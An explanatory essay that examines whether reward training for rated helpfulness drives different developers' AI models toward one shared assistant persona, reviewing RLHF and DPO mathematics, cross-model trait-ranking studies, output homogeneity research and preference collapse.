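# Does training for helpfulness select a single narrow assistant persona?

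## What does it mean to say that reward selects one assistant character?

An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people's requests in conversation. Assistants from different developers tend to answer in much the same manner. For example, when asked "Why do humans crave sugar?", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in headed sections with bold labels and bullet points. It said that sugar gave our ancestors quick energy, that eating it releases dopamine in the brain, and that our food has changed faster than our biology. It ended with a mild reminder that moderation takes effort. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) reproduce this answer in *The Persona Selection Model* because the model wrote of "our bodies" as if it had one, but the answer also illustrates the manner that assistants tend to share. The question didn't require headings, and a comedian or a grandmother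 would have answered quite differently. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared nine models from nine developers and found that all of them leaned towards the systematic and methodical and away from the foolish and sycophantic. The models differed more in traits such as poetic and playful.

One explanation for the likeness between these models is that developers reward them for responses that people rate helpful and harmless. According to this selection explanation, any such reward drives a model towards the same orderly, careful, polite and eager character, whoever does the training. It is also called the attractor explanation, because models that start out different would end up with the same character.

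### How a base model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, including books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. The resulting base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering people. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If you ask the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might set out the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on a random web page.

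To predict human writing well, a base model has to learn how a wide variety of people write and behave. A persona is a character that a language model can speak as, with stable traits, values and manner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares personas to Hamlet, whose goals and temperament we can discuss even though he never existed. A base model can produce many personas, including a passable assistant if the prompt opens with sample conversations with a helpful assistant.

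Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. The classic public account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released the same year. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate example responses written by a team of 40 hired contractors. The SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts.

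Preference data came next. It records which of two or more responses a rater judged better. Comparing answers is often easier than writing a good one. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the model's responses to about 33,000 prompts. Preference data can also come from a model, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, where the model follows a written list of principles, as Lambert explains in *An Introduction to Character Training*.

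A reward model then learns from these comparisons to give any response a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, which ties scores to choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $d$ for the lead of one response's score over another's. The probability that a rater prefers the response with that lead is

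$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. If six raters in ten prefer one response and four prefer the other, the formula gives the first a lead of about 0.4 points. The minority's preference only reduces that lead and never becomes a separate target.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The model, written $\pi$, adjusts its probabilities to maximise

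$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second, the KL penalty, lowers the total as the model moves away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that came out of SFT. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it began and the less influence the reward has. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and because without a restraint the model may collapse onto single high-scoring answers. Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

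Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a model's own probabilities, measured against those of the starting model, already imply a score for every response. Training can therefore work on the preference data directly. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

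where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Since the objective is the same, "reward" in the selection explanation covers DPO as well.

Some developers now add character training, which Lambert describes as post-training designed to build chosen traits, values and manner into the model. Anthropic made it an explicit stage with Claude 3 in 2024. Character training complicates the question of whether reward selects the character, because the result then depends on what the developer specified and not only on what raters prefer. The boldest claim of the selection explanation is that reward produced the assistant character even where nobody specified it.

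### Repetition, a settled persona and a shared persona

People who discuss "sameness" in AI tend to conflate three things: one model repeating its outputs, one model settling on one persona, and different developers' models sharing a persona. They often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Repetition within a model is the easiest to observe. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses even though many would be acceptable. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity with a tool that turns sentences into numbers. In 79 per cent of cases the average similarity was above 0.8. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answer the same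 prompt with different ideas also score above 0.8, because they share a topic and a format. Pairs from the original experiment pass that threshold two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the repetition.

A model can repeat itself without expressing any particular persona. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that the sum was correct but began its reply with "No", then took that back and apologised. They trace this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes-or-no arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model was trying to portray an assistant and failing, but the habit fits no recognisable character, since a knowledgeable helper would not answer "No" and a contrarian would not apologise. A single persona can also produce varied output, as when a poet with a settled character writes a hundred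 different poems.

A model has a settled persona if it keeps returning to a default character. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the internal workings of a Gemma model, found that four role-play personas kept a substantial core of the features that mark the model's default Assistant. But *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which linked the default persona to a single direction in a model's internal activity, called the model's position along that direction "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can push the model away from its default, and some ordinary conversations make it drift.

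A model's settled persona also need not be one that other models share. Lambert shows five versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained to have sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic characters. When asked "Where can I buy steroids?", the sarcastic version joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, while the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone. If five developers had each released one version, each model would have had a settled persona, but users would have met five different manners. All five versions refused the request, but they may have inherited this from the starting model, which had already gone through post-training and also refused.

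The shared assistant character consists of the traits that the default personas of different developers' models have in common. Shared wording is limited evidence for it, because personas with different traits can use the same words. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a short description of a line of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". This is standard advertising language, which a brash persona could have written as easily as a careful one. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. The image is clearly common across these models, but a sarcastic persona could use it as easily as a caring one.

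### The four premises

The selection explanation sets out to account for the shared character, and it needs four premises to get there.

1. Optimising for ratings concentrates a model's probability on the responses that score highest, and with them on the persona those responses express.
2. Different developers' raters and reward models favour the same things.
3. Among personas that would otherwise earn equal ratings, the most typical one wins.
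4. The result does not depend on copying. A developer who had never seen another assistant, or another developer's guidelines and methods, would arrive at the same character.

Concentration alone would give each developer a model with a settled persona, but that persona might be different each time. Concentration also applies first to responses, and getting from favoured responses to a favoured character requires a separate explanation. One candidate is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects and refines a character that the base model had already learned.

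Developers reward more similar behavior when their raters agree. There is evidence that raters within one company agree. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, and reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the choices of others well. But OpenAI recruited both groups through the same two firms, Scale AI and Upwork, and both judged the same models. The premise requires raters at different companies to agree, both on whether a response does what the user asked and on its manner.

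Even if raters everywhere agreed, they might like a brisk expert and a warm tutor equally well. The reward would then favor neither, and one developer's model could become the expert while another's became the tutor. Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text among responses of equal merit. If it extends from sentences to characters, it would break the tie, because the more familiar character would earn slightly more reward at every developer. The explanation therefore depends on the third premise more than that premise's modest wording suggests. Without it, the explanation predicts a group of acceptable characters, and different models might end up with different ones.

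To say that reward selects one assistant character is to claim that assistants would be alike even if their developers had worked in isolation, without copying. Nobody can now observe that situation directly, but an explanation by selection requires the claim to be true. If the likeness would vanish without copying, reward may have refined the shared character, but it did not select it.

The four premises can be read more or less strictly. In the strong form, any reward for rated helpfulness and harmlessness is enough to produce the same assistant character, whatever the base model, the raters or the developer's intentions. One clear case of a developer training for such ratings and getting a settled persona of a plainly different kind would refute this form. The disagreement over poetic and playful traits already casts some doubt on it, and its defenders have to say that those traits are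 not part of the shared character.

In the weak form of the claim, reward is one of several causes of a shared assistant character. Krishna and colleagues take a similar view when they call the convergence "overdetermined" and list causes that developers have in common: similar pretraining text, overlapping pools of raters with shared cultural assumptions, and similar safety constraints. The weak form is more plausible and much harder to refute, because the dispute becomes how similar assistants would remain without the other causes. Overlapping raters complicate the question, because two developers who hire the same contractors will end up with reward models that agree even though neither copied the other. That agreement is little evidence of what raters elsewhere would reward.

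### The rival explanations

Recipe copying means that developers adopted one another's goals, guidelines and training methods, as when Ouyang and colleagues took the aim of a "helpful, honest, harmless" model from earlier work by Askell and others. Data copying means that a model learned from another assistant's outputs, either because its developer deliberately trained it on them or because they appeared in text on the web. The pretraining explanation is that base models already tend towards the character because they learned from similar text.

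All three can be partly true, along with the selection explanation. Base models might lean slightly towards a helpful professional, and raters might reward that tendency until it became a fixed character. Transcripts of that assistant could then spread across the web and into the next developer's pretraining text, strengthening the tendency before any rater had seen the new model. In that case, the premises about concentration, common taste and typicality hold, but the premise about copying fails.

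## How alike are the characters of different developers' models?

These explanations all address the same similarity between assistants, so it matters how strong that similarity is. If assistants are alike only in being competent and civil, almost any account of their training could explain it. A close match across dozens of separate traits would be harder to explain. Researchers have measured the similarity by asking models to choose between traits and by comparing different models' responses to the same request. The first method tests character more directly, but most of the research uses the second.

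### Which traits models choose

Krishna and colleagues made the most direct measurement, using a method from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). Asking a model to describe its own personality works badly because its description only weakly matches people's impressions of it. Maiya and colleagues instead gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to choose one to adopt without revealing its choice. The model then answered a user's request, and a second model judged which trait the answer expressed.

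Krishna and colleagues ran this test 10,256 times on each of nine models, drawing the pairs at random from a list of 144 traits, so each trait came up about 142 times per model. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 VL, Ministral and Trinity-Mini.

They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are best known from chess. A trait gains points when the model adopts it over another, and gains more if the other trait has a high score. A score of 1000 is neutral. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of being chosen over it. GPT-5.1's scores for a group of creative traits, including poetic, humorous and bold, averaged 757, the lowest of any model. A trait with that score would be chosen over a neutral one about one time in five.

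Each model's scores rank the 144 traits, and a rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average across the 36 pairs of models was 0.763. The correlation was lowest between Qwen and Trinity (0.636) and highest between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (0.906). GPT-5.1's ranking was therefore closer to that of an Anthropic model than to that of OpenAI's own earlier GPT-4o (0.831).

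The models agreed more on some traits than on others. The table below groups the traits into bands by average rank and gives the typical standard deviation in each band, which measures how far the models' ranks for a trait lie from its average.

| Average rank | Standard deviation of ranks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | technical, elaborate, confident |
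| 51–100 | 22.5 | reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | excitable, passionate, competitive |

Six of the nine models ranked "structured" first, and the other three ranked it second, sixth and ninth. Every model put "foolish" and "sycophantic" in its bottom 15. The models disagreed most about traits such as "poetic" and "playful", whose ranks had standard deviations of 36.8 and 31.1. Random rankings would give about 42, so the models agreed on "poetic" only slightly more than they would by chance.

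Some of this pattern follows from how the ranking is calculated. A trait can only average near the top if nearly every model ranks it there, so sorting by average rank guarantees some agreement at both ends. Traits in the middle also tend to have similar scores, so losing a few comparisons can move one many places. But noise would not explain why the same models repeatedly fall on the same side. Grok, Qwen and Ministral scored creative traits close to neutral, while GPT-5.1 usually avoided them. All nine models still scored a group of assistant traits, including methodical, factual and focused, above the creative group.

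Krishna and colleagues also conclude that models agree more closely about what to express than about what to avoid. But their top band holds 20 traits and their bottom band holds 44. Averaged over the top 50 traits instead, the standard deviation is 14.8, close to the 15.7 at the bottom. They did find that models disagree noticeably about the 20 least expressed traits, so the difference may be real, but the headline figures exaggerate it.

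These results strongly support the familiar description of assistants as orderly and analytical. They give weaker support to the idea that assistants are eager, since "excitable" and "passionate" both fall in the lowest band.

### How much agreement is a lot?

Zero is a low baseline for judging a correlation of 0.763, because any competent helper would rank "precise" above "foolish". A brisk expert and a warm tutor would both do so, and their rankings would correlate even though their characters are clearly different.

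Maiya and colleagues' experiment offers a better yardstick. They found an average correlation of 0.44 between the trait rankings of three developers' small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). After they trained all three to have the same persona, a gentle assistant with a deep love for all living beings, the average rose to 0.87. The nine models' 0.763 is closer to the second figure, so the rankings of frontier models from separate companies are almost as similar as those of three models deliberately trained to be alike. The comparison is rough, because Maiya and colleagues used much smaller models and ran more comparisons on each.

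The lower figure counts against the strong form of the selection explanation, in which any reward for helpfulness leads to one character. All three small models had already been post-trained by their developers, yet they still had recognisably different characters. Qwen leaned towards the methodical and formal, Llama was more often colloquial, and Gemma was excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious. A defender could reply that small models are worse at adopting a trait on request, which would make their scores noisier, or that their developers had optimised them less heavily. Neither reply is unreasonable, but both imply that how alike the models are depends on more than whether helpfulness was rewarded.

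The measurement has other weaknesses. The list of traits is fixed, and Maiya and colleagues describe it as a broad subset, not a complete inventory. Single words can't capture, for example, when an assistant volunteers an opinion or how it responds to a grieving user. If models differ mainly in behaviour like this, the test will miss the difference. The forced choice also measures which of two traits a model leans towards, but the model may show neither when nobody asks it to choose.

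A more serious problem is that a single judge, GLM-4.5 Air, made every decision. If it tended to label any answer with bullet points "structured", all nine models would score highly on that trait, and their rankings would look more alike than they are. Krishna and colleagues chose a base model as judge to reduce such bias, and they left out the GLM family's own assistants because a judge can favour models related to it. They accept that this may not have been enough. Maiya and colleagues used the same judge, so their measure could have the same biases. Krishna and colleagues recommend repeating the work with human raters and other judges, which would be the most useful check on the 0.763 figure.

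Krishna and colleagues also tested only single replies. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that some ordinary conversations make a model drift from its default persona, and two models that start out alike might drift in different directions. To save money, Krishna and colleagues used smaller versions of several of the nine models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.5. They expect their results to carry over to the larger models because models in one family tend to have similar abilities and make similar errors. But a developer could still give its largest model a different manner, even if its abilities are similar.

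### Shared ideas and separate habits

Studies of what models write cover many more models but provide less evidence about character. Jiang and colleagues also compared 25 models with one another on their 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and was highest between DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself," but that match isn't evidence of likeness between developers.

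As a point of reference for these figures, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is far too easy to exceed. They compared answers that meet the same request with different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

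This objection undermines much of the cross-model result. At the bottom of the range, answers from two developers' models were about as similar as two answers that express different ideas, though the top of the range is clearly higher. The excess of pairs with similarity above 0.8 that remained after the check came from answers from a single model, so it is evidence of repetition within models and doesn't settle how alike different developers' models are.

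They also reconsidered a test by Jiang and colleagues, who had pooled 1,250 answers to a request, 50 from each model, and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if every model had a distinct style, and from about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. The models' styles evidently overlap but are not identical.

Counting ideas gives firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, a larger share than in their own sample of newer ones. Models from different companies clearly tend to produce the same image. Yet time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus,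 so a group of human writers might do much the same. Jiang and colleagues did not ask any human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared people with models on a narrower task. They gave creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. In one of these, the Alternate Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object such as a fork. They measured how far apart two participants' lists were in meaning, where zero means no difference. The average distance was 0.738 between two people and 0.459 between two models. Some of that gap came from the form of the answers, but people still varied more when the comparison included only one-word uses (0.850 versus 0.708). Telling the models to be as original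 and bold as possible raised their distance only to 0.576.

Models from different developers were barely more varied than models from a single developer. On a longer list of objects, the average distance between five of Meta's Llama models was 0.441, and between models from different companies it was 0.445. The test included too few models to detect a small difference, but a user who wanted fresh ideas would have gained little by switching to another company's assistant.

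Wenger and Kenett's results partly address the objection about human baselines. On these tests, models from separate developers are more alike than people are. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so the similarity isn't due to every model answering badly. But similar answers don't establish similar characters, since two very different characters could both think of using a fork as a plant marker.

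To learn about character from writing, we need to separate the meaning of an answer from its form. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual similarity scores do this poorly. When people rated 90 pairs of answers, the scores correlated moderately with their ratings of shared meaning (0.417), but the correlation with their ratings of shared form (0.140) was too weak to distinguish from chance. The high scores in earlier studies are therefore very little evidence that models write in a similar way.

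Qiu and colleagues used 25 separate measures instead, on 18 models and 279 requests. For each measure they took the average distance between two answers from the same model, $D_{\text{intra}}$, between answers from different models, $D_{\text{inter}}$, and between random answers, $D_{\text{random}}$. They combined these as

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

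$N$ is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random answers do. It was 0.905 for overall meaning, 0.797 for emotional tone and 0.341 for one measure of shared wording. It was lowest, at 0.115 and 0.101, for the stock ways in which a model opens and closes a reply.

The formula exaggerates that last contrast. If a habit, such as how a model opens its replies, doesn't depend on the request, $D_{\text{random}}$ and $D_{\text{inter}}$ will be close however similar the models are, because random answers mostly come from different models. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat $N$ as a relative ranking. The distances themselves are safer to interpret, and they show the same contrast. For openings, the distance was 0.068 within a model and 0.324 between models, nearly five times as large. For emotional tone, it was 0.062 within a model and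 0.115 between models, less than twice as large.

Assistants therefore have a fairly similar emotional tone, but each has its own habits of presentation. Models also differed sharply in their use of headings, with distances of 0.080 and 0.404, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's headed answer about sugar is less typical of assistants than it first appears. Models were more alike in their use of bulleted and numbered lists, with distances of 0.072 and 0.161.

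### Has the likeness grown?

If the selection explanation is right and developers have been optimising harder for ratings over time, their models should have become more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trend in 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed uses for ten objects and answered the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The researchers sorted the models into nine successive release periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period.

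On the Alternate Uses Test, the average distance between two providers' models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the everyday requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the result wasn't due to companies with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The distance fell every time on both sets of requests.

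The direction of the trend is therefore secure on this measure, but its size depends heavily on the task. The fall was substantial, about a fifth, in a test that explicitly asks for unusual ideas. On requests that resemble ordinary use, it was only around 5 per cent in more than three years. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model to each request, and they list response length among the things that still need checking. Length could matter a good deal, because two long lists of uses have more chances to overlap than two short ones. The researchers also say they could not account for models that learned from one another or from the same data, so the trend is as consistent with copying as with selection.

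Qiu and colleagues used a wider set of measures and reached a different conclusion. They followed five families of openly available models, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite, with one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. On the usual similarity score, the distance between families fell by 10 per cent, in line with Patel and colleagues' finding. But when they matched the answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6 per cent. The sentence-level measure deserves more weight because it correlated better with people's judgements of meaning (0.606 against 0.417).

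In style, models from different families became more alike in their use of lists, where the distance between them fell by 39.8 per cent, and in how they divided answers into paragraphs. They became less alike in the length of their answers, the range of their vocabulary and especially their stock openings and closings. The distance for closings rose by 169 per cent. Of the 21 measures of difference between families that changed reliably, 14 increased. Models also became more repetitive over the same period. Of the 22 measures of variation within a model that changed reliably, 17 fell.

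Counting measures can mislead, since a change in closing phrases counts as much as a change in meaning. Qiu and colleagues also studied only 15 models for this trend, most of them small, and the sizes varied from one release to the next. Even so, their results count against treating growing repetition as proof that different developers' models are becoming more alike. They are what one would expect if each company's training concentrated its model on a different set of habits. That would support the selection explanation's premise that optimisation concentrates a model's responses, but not its premise that every developer's raters and reward models rate the same responses highly.

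Neither study tracked traits over time. Models' ideas may have converged since 2023 while their characters remained just as different, or the reverse.

### How strong the shared character is

This evidence suggests that developers' models share a moderately strong set of priorities, but not a complete personality. They put method, precision and analysis ahead of imagination and humour, avoid foolishness and flattery, and write with a similar emotional tone. They still differ considerably in how poetic or playful they are, and in how they open, lay out and close a reply. We can be only moderately confident about the shared priorities, because the direct evidence for them comes mainly from one experiment with one judge.

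Usefulness alone could account for part of this similarity. All nine developers could see, without copying one another, that an assistant should be precise and not foolish. It is more informative that all nine models scored the assistant traits above the creative ones, because precision doesn't rule out a sense of humour. A witty expert can explain a tax form as accurately as a dry one, and many people would enjoy the explanation more.

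## How does optimising for ratings concentrate a model on a few ways of responding?

RLHF can turn raters' slight preference for one way of responding into an almost exclusive one in the model. For example, if raters like a dry expert slightly more than a witty one, the model might become dry almost all the time. This effect comes from the training objective itself, so it would occur even if training worked perfectly.

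### The solution to the objective

For each prompt $x$, the ideal trained model $\pi$ maximises the average score $r(x,y)$ of its responses $y$, minus β times a KL term that measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL term is the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over $\pi$'s responses, so it is zero if training has changed nothing.

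This problem has an exact solution, from which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive most of their results:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the solution because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when the trained model $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

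The exponential amplifies small differences in reward. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, and one scores 0.1 points higher. At β = 1, the higher-scoring response becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.1 it becomes 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used setting, it becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. We therefore can't compare two developers' values of β without knowing the scale of their rewards.

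In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the same formula as a way of updating beliefs. The starting model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the ideal trained model is the posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses this interpretation to explain that a KL penalty helps to preserve the original model's fluency and diversity because it makes training aim at a whole distribution of responses instead of a single best one. We can also apply the interpretation to personas by treating each one as a hypothesis about who is speaking and asking how the reward changes its probability.

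### From responses to personas

Suppose that every response from the starting model comes from one of several personas. Persona $k$ speaks with probability $p(k)$ and, when it does, gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_k(y|x)$. The starting model is then a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) = \sum_k p(k)\, \pi_k(y|x)$$

If we put this sum into the solution and add up the new probabilities of all the responses that came from persona $k$, we get that persona's new weight:

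$$p^*(k) = \frac{p(k)\, \mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta) \mid k]}{Z(x)}$$

The expectation is an average over persona $k$'s own responses, so a persona gains weight if its average is higher than the whole mixture's.

For example, a starting model might respond as an orderly expert 50 per cent of the time, as a warm tutor 30 per cent and as a comedian 20 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each persona has its own fixed reward.

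| Persona | Starting weight | Reward | New weight at β = 1 | New weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly expert | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Warm tutor | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Comedian | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.0025 |

At β = 0.1, the expert's 0.2-point lead over the tutor divides the tutor's weight relative to the expert's by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The expert's 0.5-point lead over the comedian divides the comedian's relative weight by $e^5$, or about 148. The comedian's share of responses falls from one in five to one in 400, so most users would never encounter the comedian. At β = 1, the same rewards barely change the mixture.

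If all three personas earned equal rewards, their weights would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues show this in a small simulation, where an answer that started out 15 times as likely as an equally good one was still 15 times as likely after training. When raters have no preference between personas, the ideal trained model keeps the starting model's mix of personas, as expected under the pretraining explanation.

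When rewards do differ, β determines whether the starting model or the raters have more influence. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two groups of responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The lower-scoring group starts out almost seven times as likely, and it stays more likely as long as β is above about 0.13. Below that, the higher-scoring group becomes more likely. So the selection and pretraining explanations can both be right about this step, because the formula multiplies a starting weight by a reward factor and either can dominate.

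### Consistent and erratic personas

A persona's average reward doesn't fully determine how well it does, because the exponential gives extra weight to its best responses. If a persona's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)] = \exp\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

The persona does as well as one that always scores $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The added term, $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, favours personas whose scores vary more, and it grows as β shrinks.

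For example, a consistent expert might earn rewards with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while an erratic wit earns rewards with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At β = 0.1, the expert does as well as if it always earned 1.05, and the wit as if it always earned 1.25. The wit's weight relative to the expert's therefore grows by a factor of about 7.4, even though raters like its responses less on average. The expert's relative weight grows only if β is above 0.2.

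The surviving wit would also respond very differently from the original, because training changes the probabilities of responses within each persona. At β = 0.1, the wit's average reward would rise from 0.8 to 1.7, a score that fewer than one in 700 of its original responses reached. These results all depend on the long upper tail of the normal distribution, so a reward model with a maximum score would give the wit less of an advantage.

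The shared persona is orderly and careful, so its rewards are presumably more consistent than those of a witty persona. Stronger optimisation could then select against it, unless its average reward is high enough to offset the high rewards for the witty persona's best jokes. This undermines any version of the selection explanation in which stronger optimisation always favours the safest persona.

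### Preference collapse

The same amplification applies when raters disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one response's lead over another is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers it, so the solution raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. The table below shows how often the ideal trained model would give response A instead of response B if the starting model gave them equally often.

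| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. As β gets smaller, the model gives the minority's preferred answer less and less often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can occur even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, a perfect reward model records that split, but the objective doesn't require the model to give B 40 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that where groups of people disagree, both RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference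 by several orders of magnitude.

Xiao and colleagues focus on another cause of preference collapse, a lopsided starting model. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer A, but the starting model gives B 99 times as often as A. At β = 1, the trained model would still give A only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Preference collapse can therefore favour the response that most raters like less.

When they drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But they suggest that length may be partly responsible. A model generates text piece by piece, and multiplying the probabilities of many pieces makes any particular long response extremely unlikely. A large gap between the probabilities of two responses is little evidence about personas, because a persona can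 be expressed in a vast number of wordings, and its probability is the sum of all of theirs.

A model can learn from comparisons without preference collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* explains that the KL penalty has two parts. One rewards variety in the trained model's responses, and the other rewards responses that the starting model would have found likely. A single coefficient, β, controls both, so a developer who weakens the starting model's influence also weakens the incentive for variety.

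Xiao and colleagues tried keeping only the incentive for variety, at the strength that would make the model match its raters' preferences. OPT-1.3B then produced text so unpredictable that it was close to gibberish, although Llama-2-7B's output was much better. A revised version, which still penalised responses to which the starting model gave low probability, kept the text readable. Compared with standard RLHF, it reduced the mismatch between model and reward model by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT.

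Developers could therefore choose an objective that concentrates responses less. If they use the standard one because they read the same papers, then the concentration is partly due to copying published training methods.

### Training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the ideal model gives only the highest-scoring responses. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two responses, it gives that response every time. When several responses tie for the highest score, any mixture of them would meet the objective equally well, but simple training methods still settle on one.

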